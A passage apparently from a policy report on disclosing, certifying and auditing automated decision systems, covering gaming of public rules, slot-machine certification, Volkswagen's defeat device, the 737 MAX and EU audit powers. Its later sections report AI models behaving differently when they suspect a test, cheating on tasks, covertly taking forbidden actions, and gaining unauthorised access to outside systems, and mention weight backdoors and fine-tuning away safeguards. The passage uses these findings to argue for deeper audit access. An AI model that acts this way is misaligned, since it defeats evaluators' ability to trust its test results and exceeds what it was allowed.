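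A decision-maker who expects gaming can raise the pass mark to offset it. For example, a lender might want to approve everyone with a true score of at least 50. If applicants value the loan at $310 and each point costs $20 to fake, they will fake up to 15 points. If the lender sets the pass mark at 65, applicants with a true score of 50 can reach it, but those with 49 can't. The lender approves the right people, but everyone with a true score from 50 to 64 has to fake points to get a loan they already deserved. Milli, Miller and colleagues examined this burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019).

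The tax office could use random audits instead. If it also audits one in ten of the returns below the threshold, no false claim is completely safe, even though the rule is public. But the fine must exceed $13,275 for cheating to lose money on average, because the woman stands to gain $1,475 nine times out of ten. Kroll and colleagues also point out that a person picked at random may wonder whether she was selected under the rule or on an official's whim.

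Keeping the threshold secret doesn't fully solve the problem either. An accountant with thousands of clients can see which returns are audited and estimate the threshold, which benefits the clients who can afford that accountant.

### What people can fake

The audit threshold is easy to game because filers write the number themselves. Cofone and Strandburg argue that most rules give people much less room. They count behaviour as gaming only if it wins someone a decision they don't deserve. In their view, a disclosure can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions hold together:

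1. The rule uses an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost, as in Hardt and colleagues' inequality.
4. The change improves a person's result without making her any more deserving.

The second and fourth conditions separate three kinds of information that a rule might use.

| Information | Example | What a person who knows the rule can do |
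|---|---|---|
| She can fake it | deductions she reports herself | report $9,900 |
| She can only improve it | unpaid debts in a lender's records | pay them off |
| She cannot alter it | her age, a past conviction | nothing |

The risk of gaming does little to justify keeping a lender's code secret unless borrowers can fake the information it uses. If a borrower learns that unpaid debts count against her and pays them off, the lender gets a safer customer. If she learns that her age counts against her, she can't change it, but knowing may help her challenge the rule.

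The same information can belong in two rows. An applicant who learns that the lender marks down her postcode could move house, but giving her cousin's address would be much cheaper. The risk of false answers depends largely on how well the decision-maker checks them. A tax office that gets wage figures directly from employers leaves workers little chance to fake them.

This weakens the case of CNAF, the French family benefits agency, for keeping its current scoring model secret from fraudsters. In older versions, having a low income or living in a poor neighbourhood raised a family's score, and most families can't easily change either. If a parent found a job to lower the score, that would be an outcome the state wants. CNAF has a better argument for keeping secret any factors based on what families declare and nobody verifies, but it could withhold those and publish the rest.

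The objection often fails at the first condition when a rule defines what people are entitled to. The heating allowance's income limit is the legal test itself, not a stand-in for something else, and it is already public in the statute. A claimant who hides part of her income commits the same fraud whether or not she has seen the code.

People also game systems whose rules are secret. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who worked together in online communities to outwit the company's system, while Uber kept closing the loopholes they found. They also cite a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues that found that publishing a machine-learning model may improve its predictions even though some people game it.

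### Error rates for the public, code for a reviewer

Where gaming is a real danger, Cofone and Strandburg's suggestion to publish error rates and show code only to regulators is appealing. Reporting that 70% of the people audited had done nothing wrong shows taxpayers that the system often picks the wrong people, without giving cheats any useful information.

The published rates would also help determine who must disclose more. If a system made more mistakes about one social group than another, or wrongly accused people far more often than it missed offenders, a legal presumption would require the decision-maker to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. This puts the burden of explaining a suspicious result on the organisation that has the information.

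The proposal depends on measuring the errors, which is hard. Suppose the tax office receives 100,000 returns, audits the 1,000 that look most suspicious and finds 300 cheats. It knows that it audited 700 people who hadn't cheated, but not how many cheats it missed. To estimate that, it has to audit some of the other 99,000 at random. If it checks 500 and finds 10 cheats, it has probably missed about 1,980. A lender has a worse problem, because it can only find out whether the people it refused would have repaid by lending to some of them.

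Averages can also hide a serious fault. BOSCO could have had a low error rate overall while refusing widows who qualified for the discount. A comparison between men and women might not have revealed this, and nobody would have thought to publish a rate for widows on particular pensions without already suspecting a problem. Civio found the error by comparing the program's documents with the law. For programs that apply fixed rules, publishing the rules is probably more useful than publishing error rates, and the risk of gaming is seldom a good reason to keep the rules secret.

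The organisation under scrutiny would normally calculate its own error rates, so a regulator needs enough access to check them. Spain had no regulator that could have checked BOSCO's error rates.

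## Certification: an authorised body vouches for the system

Spain's Supreme Court ordered the release of BOSCO's code partly because no independent authority was making sure that such programs worked. Aviation has had such authorities for decades. Airline passengers don't read the software that helps fly the plane, and few would learn anything from it. They rely on a competent body to certify that the aircraft's design meets a set standard. AI code could likewise stay private, with the public relying on a certificate.

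The proposal assumes three things:

1. There is a standard precise enough for a system to fail it.
2. The certifier is competent and independent of the builder.
3. The version in use is identical to the version that passed.

Even in aviation, the regulator may read little of the code. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airliner software, the developer must at least submit a plan, a summary of the work and an index identifying the exact software version. The code can stay with the developer, and the regulator's staff may inspect it there.

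### Slot machines

Gambling regulators come closest to meeting all three conditions. They have good reason to try, because a casino could profit from a rigged machine and a player can't tell rigging from bad luck.

The standard is partly numerical. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), the mathematics of every wager must return at least 75% of the money staked. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) adds that random selection must pass a chi-squared test, which measures how far results stray from what chance predicts:

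χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

Suppose a reel has ten equally likely symbols. In 1,000 spins, each should appear about 100 times. If eight appear exactly 100 times, one 130 times and one 70 times, the sum is 9 + 9 = 18. A fair reel exceeds 16.9 only about one time in twenty, so this one fails at the 95% level. (A fair reel will sometimes fail too, so one bad result is a reason to test again.)

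No such test will catch a cheat that stays inactive during testing. Eddie Tipton, who ran information security for an association of US lotteries, hid code in its number generators that made draws predictable on three dates a year. Statistical tests on any other date would have found nothing wrong. This is one reason regulators also want someone to read the code. In Ontario, AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* requires a review to establish that a machine contains no cheat code.

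In Nevada, approval of a new machine goes roughly like this:

1. A licensed manufacturer submits the machine and its source code to a private laboratory registered with the state.
2. The laboratory reviews the code and tests the machine. It must also attest that the code it reviewed produces software materially identical to the production version.
3. The laboratory calculates a hash of each relevant file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It lists the hashes in its results, along with a statement signed under penalty of perjury.
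4. The Gaming Control Board, the state regulator, checks the submission. It may dismantle the machine or order a trial in a casino before its chair or the Nevada Gaming Commission decides whether to approve it.
5. Inspectors can later connect a laptop to a machine on the casino floor, have it calculate its hashes, and compare them with the certified ones.

Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a testing company, follows a similar method under GLI-11, its own standard for gaming machines. For a random number generator, GLI (2016) combines source code review with statistical analysis and software verification. In the simplest case, GLI compiles the manufacturer's source code itself and compares the result with the manufacturer's compiled files. Publishing the source code would not by itself show that the compiled files match it.

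Changes go through much the same process. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) tell manufacturers to describe each change in both technical and lay terms and have a laboratory certify it. In an emergency, the chair can orally approve a change meant to stop cheating or a malfunction, but the manufacturer must file the paperwork within 15 days.

The weakest point is that the manufacturer chooses the laboratory and negotiates the fee it pays, so a laboratory might be lenient with a good customer. Nevada tries to prevent this by forbidding laboratories to hold a stake in any manufacturer or help design machines. Laboratories must also report attempts to influence them and give the Board access to their premises at any time.

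Certification of slot machines is a form of disclosure. Nevada treats the source code as necessary, and a testing laboratory receives it. The few people whose job is to read the code keep it confidential from players and rival manufacturers. Slot machines therefore don't show that accountability is possible without disclosing source code.

Those people can abuse their access. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Gaming Control Board, used his knowledge of the code to rig slot machines to pay out after someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. He was caught in 1995, after an accomplice tried to collect a large keno prize in Atlantic City.

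### What a matching hash proves

The inspector's laptop usually relies on the machine to calculate its own hashes. *Empowering Regulators with GAT* (Toms, 2023), GLI's guide to this method, acknowledges that some regulators worry that a hacker who controlled the machine might program it to return the right hashes. Toms replies that the software is checked externally before installation, and that inspectors can still remove it and check it again.

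The first half of that reply is weak because the worry is about what happens after installation, but the second half is better. Nevada also requires machines to support a hash that mixes in a value chosen by the inspector, so a machine can't repeat a stored answer. A careful enough hacker could keep a clean copy of the original software and have the machine hash that, but removing the storage and examining it on other equipment would expose the substitution.

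SHA-1, the hash function Nevada uses, has a known weakness. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare two programs with the same hash, submit the honest one and install the other. An outsider would find it much harder to match the hash of an existing program. Replacing SHA-1 with a newer function would remove the problem.

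A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. If the laboratory missed a fault, every machine on the floor will match the certificate and still contain it. Expert reviewers sometimes miss faults, as Scytl's did with the Swiss voting system.

### The EU's conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses a high-risk AI system. In most cases the provider, usually the company that developed the system, carries out the assessment itself. Otherwise the assessor is normally a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

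| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses such as credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for benefits | the provider |
| Listed biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | the provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | whoever that law requires, often a notified body |

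A supplier of software that decides who gets the heating allowance would therefore assess itself. It would check its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then sign a declaration that the system complies. The documentation must include the system's general logic, main design choices, training data, test results and human oversight. Authorities can ask for it later, but no outsider has to read it before the system goes into use. Self-assessment may make the supplier more careful, but it isn't the kind of certification airline passengers rely on, where an authorised body vouches for the aircraft.

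When a notified body is involved, it examines the documentation and, where relevant, can get full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can also obtain the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means have failed and it has given reasons for the request.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have given notified bodies access to the source code at that last stage. The final text gives them access to the models and their parameters instead. For a system that learns, these are usually more useful than source code, unless the fault is in the conventional code around the model. Regulators, as distinct from notified bodies, can demand source code.

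None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements.

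The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but doesn't specify that level for software that scores borrowers. A Nevada laboratory can calculate whether a wager returns 75%. Until someone writes comparable tests for AI, two honest assessors could examine the same system and disagree about whether it passes.

The 2026 amendments also try to address a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already examine products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them if they have shown certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A manufacturer can forgo assessment by a notified body only if the law governing the product permits this and the manufacturer has applied official standards, or the EU's substitute specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

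### Models that keep changing

A slot machine may run the same program for years, but companies often retrain AI models or replace them every few months. Each retraining gives the model file a new hash, which can't show whether the change matters.

In the lender's three-weight model, anyone can calculate how retraining affects borrowers. If retraining moves the postcode weight from −2 to −2.1, the income an applicant needs in postcode 1 rises from 3 to 3.1. In a model with billions of weights, retraining may change nearly all of them slightly. Nobody can calculate the effect on borrowers by comparing the old and new weights, so the certifier has to test the model again.

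The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A lender might declare that its model will update itself every month on new repayment data, using the same inputs and staying within stated error limits. The original assessment would then cover each update. If the lender added social media posts as an input, it would probably need a new assessment.

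This is a sensible compromise, but it means the assessor has approved a range of possible models, most of which don't exist yet. The approval is only as reliable as the limits and the tests that enforce them. If the lender checks only the average error, an update could treat one group of applicants much worse without breaching the limit.

Agents are harder still to certify. If a company changes the system prompt or a tool, the agent may behave quite differently even though a hash of its weights still matches. To certify the whole agent, the assessor would need a record of every part and a rule about which changes require new tests. If the model runs on the builder's own servers, an inspector also can't walk up to it with a laptop, as she could to a gambling machine on a casino floor.

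Strict rules about changes can also discourage repairs. Under the 2026 amendments, a type of high-risk system already on the market before the new rules apply can generally stay there without meeting them, provided its design doesn't change significantly. A company with an old scoring model therefore has a reason not to redesign it, even if doing so would make it fairer.

### Certifying the organisation

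One way round the problem is to certify the organisation that makes or uses the system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained such a certificate.

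The certificate doesn't depend on a particular version of a model, so it remains valid when the model changes, but it also doesn't establish that any model works properly. Suppose the heating agency has a written procedure for testing its program, trains its staff and logs every complaint. An auditor could reasonably certify its management system even though the program refuses eligible households that have lodgers. A good management system should lead the agency to find the error sooner, but those households can't tell from the certificate whether their refusals were correct.

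A product certificate can also be wrong, but a test of the product can disprove its claim. IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, is closer to product certification because it applies to a particular machine. For the AI Act, European standards bodies set out to write a separate quality management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should therefore ask which parts of the organisation it covers and what separate evidence there is about the product.

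### Volkswagen: a test the software could recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests in the US and Europe. In these tests, technicians place a car on rollers and drive it through a fixed pattern of speeds. The engine software detected the pattern and kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, within the limit. On the road, the software let these emissions rise far above the limit.

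In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars fitted with portable equipment. On most routes, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. It admitted the cheating to US regulators only in September 2015.

Contag, Li and colleagues later worked out how the software did it, in *How They Did It* (2017). They analysed firmware, the compiled software stored in a car's engine computer, using technical documentation and without needing the source code. One function, ostensibly concerned with engine noise, tracked how far the car had travelled since it started. If the distance at each moment stayed between two stored curves, the software classified the drive as a test. The curves closely followed the official test patterns.

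The researchers then wrote a program to search for such curves. They ran it on about 900 firmware images and found a potential defeat device, the regulators' term for such software, in more than 400 of them, covering eight years. These figures don't show what share of cars had defeat devices, because the researchers did not draw a random sample of cars and one image may serve many vehicles. They also found a different device in a Fiat Chrysler car, one that relied on how long the engine had been running.

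Access to the code might have prevented the cheating if a certifier had known what to look for. US rules already required manufacturers to disclose any software function that weakened emission controls in normal driving, and Volkswagen had left this one out. An engineer with the code could have checked the company's list against it, but she would have had to suspect a function that appeared to be about noise. The code alone would have shown her only that the function compared the journey with some curves. She would also have needed the stored settings to see that the curves matched the official test.

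Road tests would have been a cheaper and more reliable safeguard, and the EU began requiring them for new models in 2017. The software was more useful for proving intent. Volkswagen could blame high readings on technical problems for more than a year, but there is no obvious innocent reason to store the official test's driving pattern in a car.

US regulators had not made that analysis easy. In July 2015, two months before Volkswagen's admission, the Environmental Protection Agency opposed copyright exemptions that would have let owners and researchers bypass the locks on car software. It feared that people would alter their engines and increase pollution.

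### The 737 MAX: a certifier that relied on the maker

Boeing's 737 MAX had a valid certificate when two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A function called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched too steeply against the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of the plane's two such sensors. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

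The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was supposed to check the MAX's design. US law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf, and it delegated more and more of this work on the MAX to Boeing employees. In its final report in 2020, the House transportation committee described an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of these employees said they had perceived undue pressure.

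The FAA also had outdated information. Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

Reading the code would probably not have prevented the crashes. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, so a reviewer who compared the code with its specification would have found that they matched. A very alert reader might have asked why the function relied on one sensor, or noticed that 2.5 degrees differed from the figure in the earlier safety assessment. But an up-to-date design document would have shown both more quickly.

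Boeing's most serious mistake was to assume that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. That information was not in the code. The FAA needed the simulator results, current documents and engineers who were free to tell Boeing that the design wasn't acceptable.

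When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, its revised software compared both sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly in response to the same event. By then, the FAA had also taken back the job of checking that each new MAX matched the approved design. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing do some of those checks again.

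## Audit access: how much an outside examiner must see

The FAA learned most of what it knew about the 737 MAX from Boeing. An outside auditor can do better only if the company gives her enough access to find out things it hasn't told her. Companies have tried to minimize that access. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system than access to its source code, and gave input-output testing as an example. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this claim unsubstantiated and describe how much an auditor misses when she can see only inputs and outputs.

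### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four main kinds of access. The table applies them to the model that scores the heating agency's claims for fraud risk.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can establish | What she cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She sends claims and sees the scores | That a particular failure exists, and roughly how common failures are among claims like those she tried | Why a claim got its score, or that no other failures exist |
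| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability the model gives to each possible answer | How close a decision was, which helps her search for failures | What most of the model is doing |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Which inputs provoke failures, and sometimes what information the model uses | What the builders knew, or where a bias came from |
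| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data and the builder's own test results | Whether the builders took care, and often the origin of a fault | How the finished model behaves, unless she can also run it |

With only black-box access, an auditor has to guess which claims might go wrong. With the weights, she can calculate gradients, which show how each small change to an input would change the output. She can then keep altering a claim in whichever direction makes a failure more likely. Many black-box attacks on AI systems use this method indirectly, by developing the attack on a model whose weights the attackers have and then trying it on the one they can't open.

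White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to conservative and liberal users in different ways. She can find examples of pandering by sending queries, but she can't show there are none. If she can read the model's internal activity, she can train a simple program to guess a user's politics from it. If the guesses are no better than chance, the chatbot probably isn't keeping track of its users' politics, so it is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

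They also want auditors to be able to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further. Developers train their models not to help with crimes, but the relevant knowledge often remains, and fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can make the model use it again. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can measure how many examples that takes.

In this scheme, source code mainly saves the auditor time, because working out the right settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months without it. Documents and data reveal more than code does about whether a model's builders were careless. If they show that the builders trained the model on the judgments of an unrepresentative group of people, for example, the auditor knows which biases to test for.

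Developers worry that deeper access would let their models and secrets leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't have to take anything away. They could write their tests using a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one, or work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors work inside nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be a greater risk than auditors.

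### Auditing as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs at least black-box access to the finished model. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, as the lender's two sets of weights showed, so an auditor can't know for certain from either one how the finished model behaves. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse them when the builder changes the design.

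Cen and Alur's position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than their papers' titles suggest. They accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned this only in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weighting early on might have made Facebook justify it.

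The two articles define white-box access differently. Cen and Alur include source code in it, while Casper and colleagues exclude it. A law or contract that promises an auditor white-box access should therefore specify whether that includes the code.

To decide how much access an audit needs beyond the minimum, Cen and Alur treat it as a hypothesis test:

H0: g(f) ≤ 0

H1: g(f) > 0

Here f is the system, and g measures how far it exceeds what a rule allows, so the system complies if g is zero or less. The auditor presumes the system complies (H0) and reports a breach (H1) only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that presumption.

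Suppose a rule forbids the lender to approve men more often than equally qualified women by more than 5 percentage points. Then

g(f) = men's approval rate − women's approval rate − 0.05

The auditor submits 100 applications from men and 100 from similar women. The program approves 60 of the men and 50 of the women, a gap of 10 points, so her estimate of g is 0.05. She can't confidently reject the presumption, because if the true gap were exactly 5 points, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in four. If she submits 2,000 applications of each kind and gets the same rates, that probability falls below one in a thousand, and she can report a breach.

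The law could also reverse the presumption and treat the lender as non-compliant until the evidence shows otherwise. The lender would then fail on the first 200 applications because they don't come close to proving that it complies, even though the same applications clear it under the original presumption.

The legal presumption of compliance also affects how much a company will show an auditor. A lender presumed compliant has reason to hand over as little as possible, since a lack of evidence works in its favour, while one that has to prove compliance will want the auditor to see more.

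New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, doesn't settle how much an auditor must see. Its rules require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify which presumption the audit tests. Statistical significance can only justify rejecting a presumption, not confirming it. If the presumption is that employers comply, a fair employer could keep supplying data and never reach a significant result.

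Once the rule, the presumption and the acceptable rate of error are settled, how much access an examiner needs is largely a statistical question. For a rule about approval rates, black-box queries may well be enough. But some questions, such as whether the builder was careless, are hard to express as a number. A rule that the program must never refuse an eligible household is much harder to test, because it concerns the worst case rather than the average.

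### Why random tests miss rare failures

Suppose the heating program wrongly refuses one eligible claim in 10,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. An auditor sends it 10,000 random eligible claims. The probability that all of them miss the fault is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

If a fault affects 1 in 10,000 eligible claims, an examiner who tests 10,000 of them has more than a one in three chance of seeing no failures. With 30,000 claims, that chance falls to about 5%. In general, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in N with 95% confidence takes about 3N queries without a failure. If the agency decides a million eligible claims a year, this fault wrongs about 100 households, so it is worth finding.

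A computer can easily run 30,000 queries, but even a million may be useless if the fault has a rare trigger. Suppose a corrupt programmer has made the program approve any claim that contains a particular eight-letter code word. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible strings of eight letters. An auditor who tries a million of them at random has roughly one chance in 209,000 of finding the word. Someone reading the source code would probably notice that the program compares claims with a meaningless string. (If the trigger were in a model's weights, she might not find it even with full access, because a skilled saboteur can make a backdoor undetectable.)

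Honest mistakes can have rare triggers too. The program might fail only when a lodger moves out in the same week that the claimant turns 66. Randomly generated claims will seldom include both events, and they never will if the auditor's test form has no field for the date a lodger left. The calculation above also assumes that her test claims resemble the real ones.

An auditor can improve her chances of finding a rare fault by choosing each query based on earlier answers, as Cen and Alur suggest. Gradients point her towards likely failures in a learned model, and source code does the same for a program made of written rules. Looking for rare faults is therefore one of the better reasons for an auditor to ask for such a program's code.

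### Models that suspect a test

Sending more queries helps only if the system treats a test like any other input. Volkswagen's engine software did not, because programmers had written it to recognise the official test. Language models can often recognise a test without being programmed to. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs of misbehaviour. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

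A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an auditor if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that allowed cheating. Adding a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. But if they hold up, an auditor whose tests are easy to recognise could misjudge how the model behaves outside tests, however many tests they run.

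Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment on OpenAI's o3. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, it took forbidden actions covertly in 24.2% of cases, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with black-box access can't run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

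A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic found signs of such awareness in the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Anthropic's white-box review of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, which leaves outsiders unsure how far to discount the model's test results.

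One remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI is working on this, after finding in one set of tests that every model, when asked, could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use. Another remedy is to give auditors deeper access. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get at least a model's full written reasoning, its internal activity, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo also thinks outsiders should be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested if the company can.

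Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 results are a good argument for the rule. Apollo's list doesn't include source code. For the largest language models, an auditor who can't have both should probably choose a way to edit the model's reasoning over the training code.

### When a regulator can demand source code

An auditor hired by a company gets whatever access the company agrees to, while a regulator may be able to compel more. Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can see the documentation and training data of a high-risk system. Article 74(13) lets them have the source code as well, on a reasoned request, but only if two conditions are both met:

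1. Access must be "necessary to assess the conformity of a high-risk AI system" with the Act's requirements for such systems.
2. The "testing or auditing procedures and verifications based on the data and documentation" that the provider supplied must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The second condition makes sense for a learned model, since testing it usually reveals more than reading its code, but less sense for written rules. A regulator who suspects that a benefits program has the wrong income limit could find the limit in the code within minutes, but must try documents and tests first. The regulator could argue that testing has "proved insufficient" if no practical number of queries would rule out a fault with a rare trigger, though no court has yet decided whether that is enough. No authority has been able to use this power to enforce the Act's requirements for high-risk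 systems, because those requirements don't apply yet.

Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It may do so either if the information it has already requested is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.) A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and does not appear to have announced any demand for source code under them by early December.

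The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission broader powers over those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter a platform's premises and demand access to, and explanations of, its "IT system, algorithms, data-handling and business practices". Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms to monitor whether a platform is complying. Neither article requires the Commission to exhaust other methods first.

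In its best-known case about an algorithm, however, the Commission first demanded less. In January 2025 it told X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system, preserve records of any changes for the rest of the year, and give it access to some of X's technical interfaces. The preservation order was useful because a recommendation system can change many times during an investigation, and a copy of the current code wouldn't show how earlier versions worked.

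### Reading Huawei's code

Britain has the longest experience of confidential code review. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to know whether Huawei's equipment put the country's phone networks at risk. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the engineers held British security clearances. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work, led by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

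The centre received the source code of Huawei products used in British networks, along with equipment to test, and its engineers found many problems. According to the board's 2019 report, the software for one mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four versions, and 304 partial copies from 14 versions. When someone found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to work out which copies needed fixing. The engineers also found that about 11% of the program's direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe variants, which can cause buffer overflows.

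The British authorities believed that poor engineering, not the Chinese state, had caused these defects. The defects still mattered, because an attacker can exploit a careless mistake as easily as a deliberate one. The board's 2020 report described flaws so serious that British operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect their networks.

For years the centre could not confirm that the code it was reading was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for building its software was so complicated and poorly controlled that the same source did not reliably produce the same program. Around 2018, after long efforts by both sides, the engineers could reproduce just one product, in a version that no British operator had yet installed. Later reports recorded progress, but from 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control.

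This shows that an auditor depends on how a company builds its software. The centre had the code, cleared staff, years of time and government backing, and its findings about bad engineering were valuable. But without reproducible builds, a clean review would have given little assurance, because a flaw could have been in whatever differed between the code reviewed and the software in use. Any regulator that demands source code under the AI Act should also ask for the tools and settings needed to rebuild the program.

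In July 2020 the UK government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers. This made its future products harder to vouch for, a risk that no code review could have revealed.

### What the AI laboratories let auditors see

No leading AI laboratory is publicly known to have a standing arrangement like the one in Banbury. Several give outside evaluators access to new models before release, but this access is mostly voluntary and its terms vary. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. METR based its conclusions partly on some of those answers, which it could not independently verify.

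Outsiders have also started to get records of incidents. In four tests of hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured it wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it found that the search had missed a set containing the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

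The prospect of outside review exposed a gap before METR had reported anything. The useful evidence was again event logs rather than source code. But an auditor who reads only the transcripts a company selects still depends on the company's own search, which in this case missed an incident the first time.

Some reformers want to replace these voluntary arrangements with regular audits. AVERI, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched in January 2026 to promote them. It has proposed four levels of assurance, from a short audit that relies heavily on what the company provides to one rigorous enough for rival countries to trust in a treaty. Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to get the same access as a company's own evaluators, unless the company can show the outsiders don't need it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already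 indicates that in-house evaluators should have access to a model's reasoning and, where appropriate, its internal activity and gradients.

American law has mostly required documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but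 legislators removed that requirement. The law does not require companies to hand over source code or weights.

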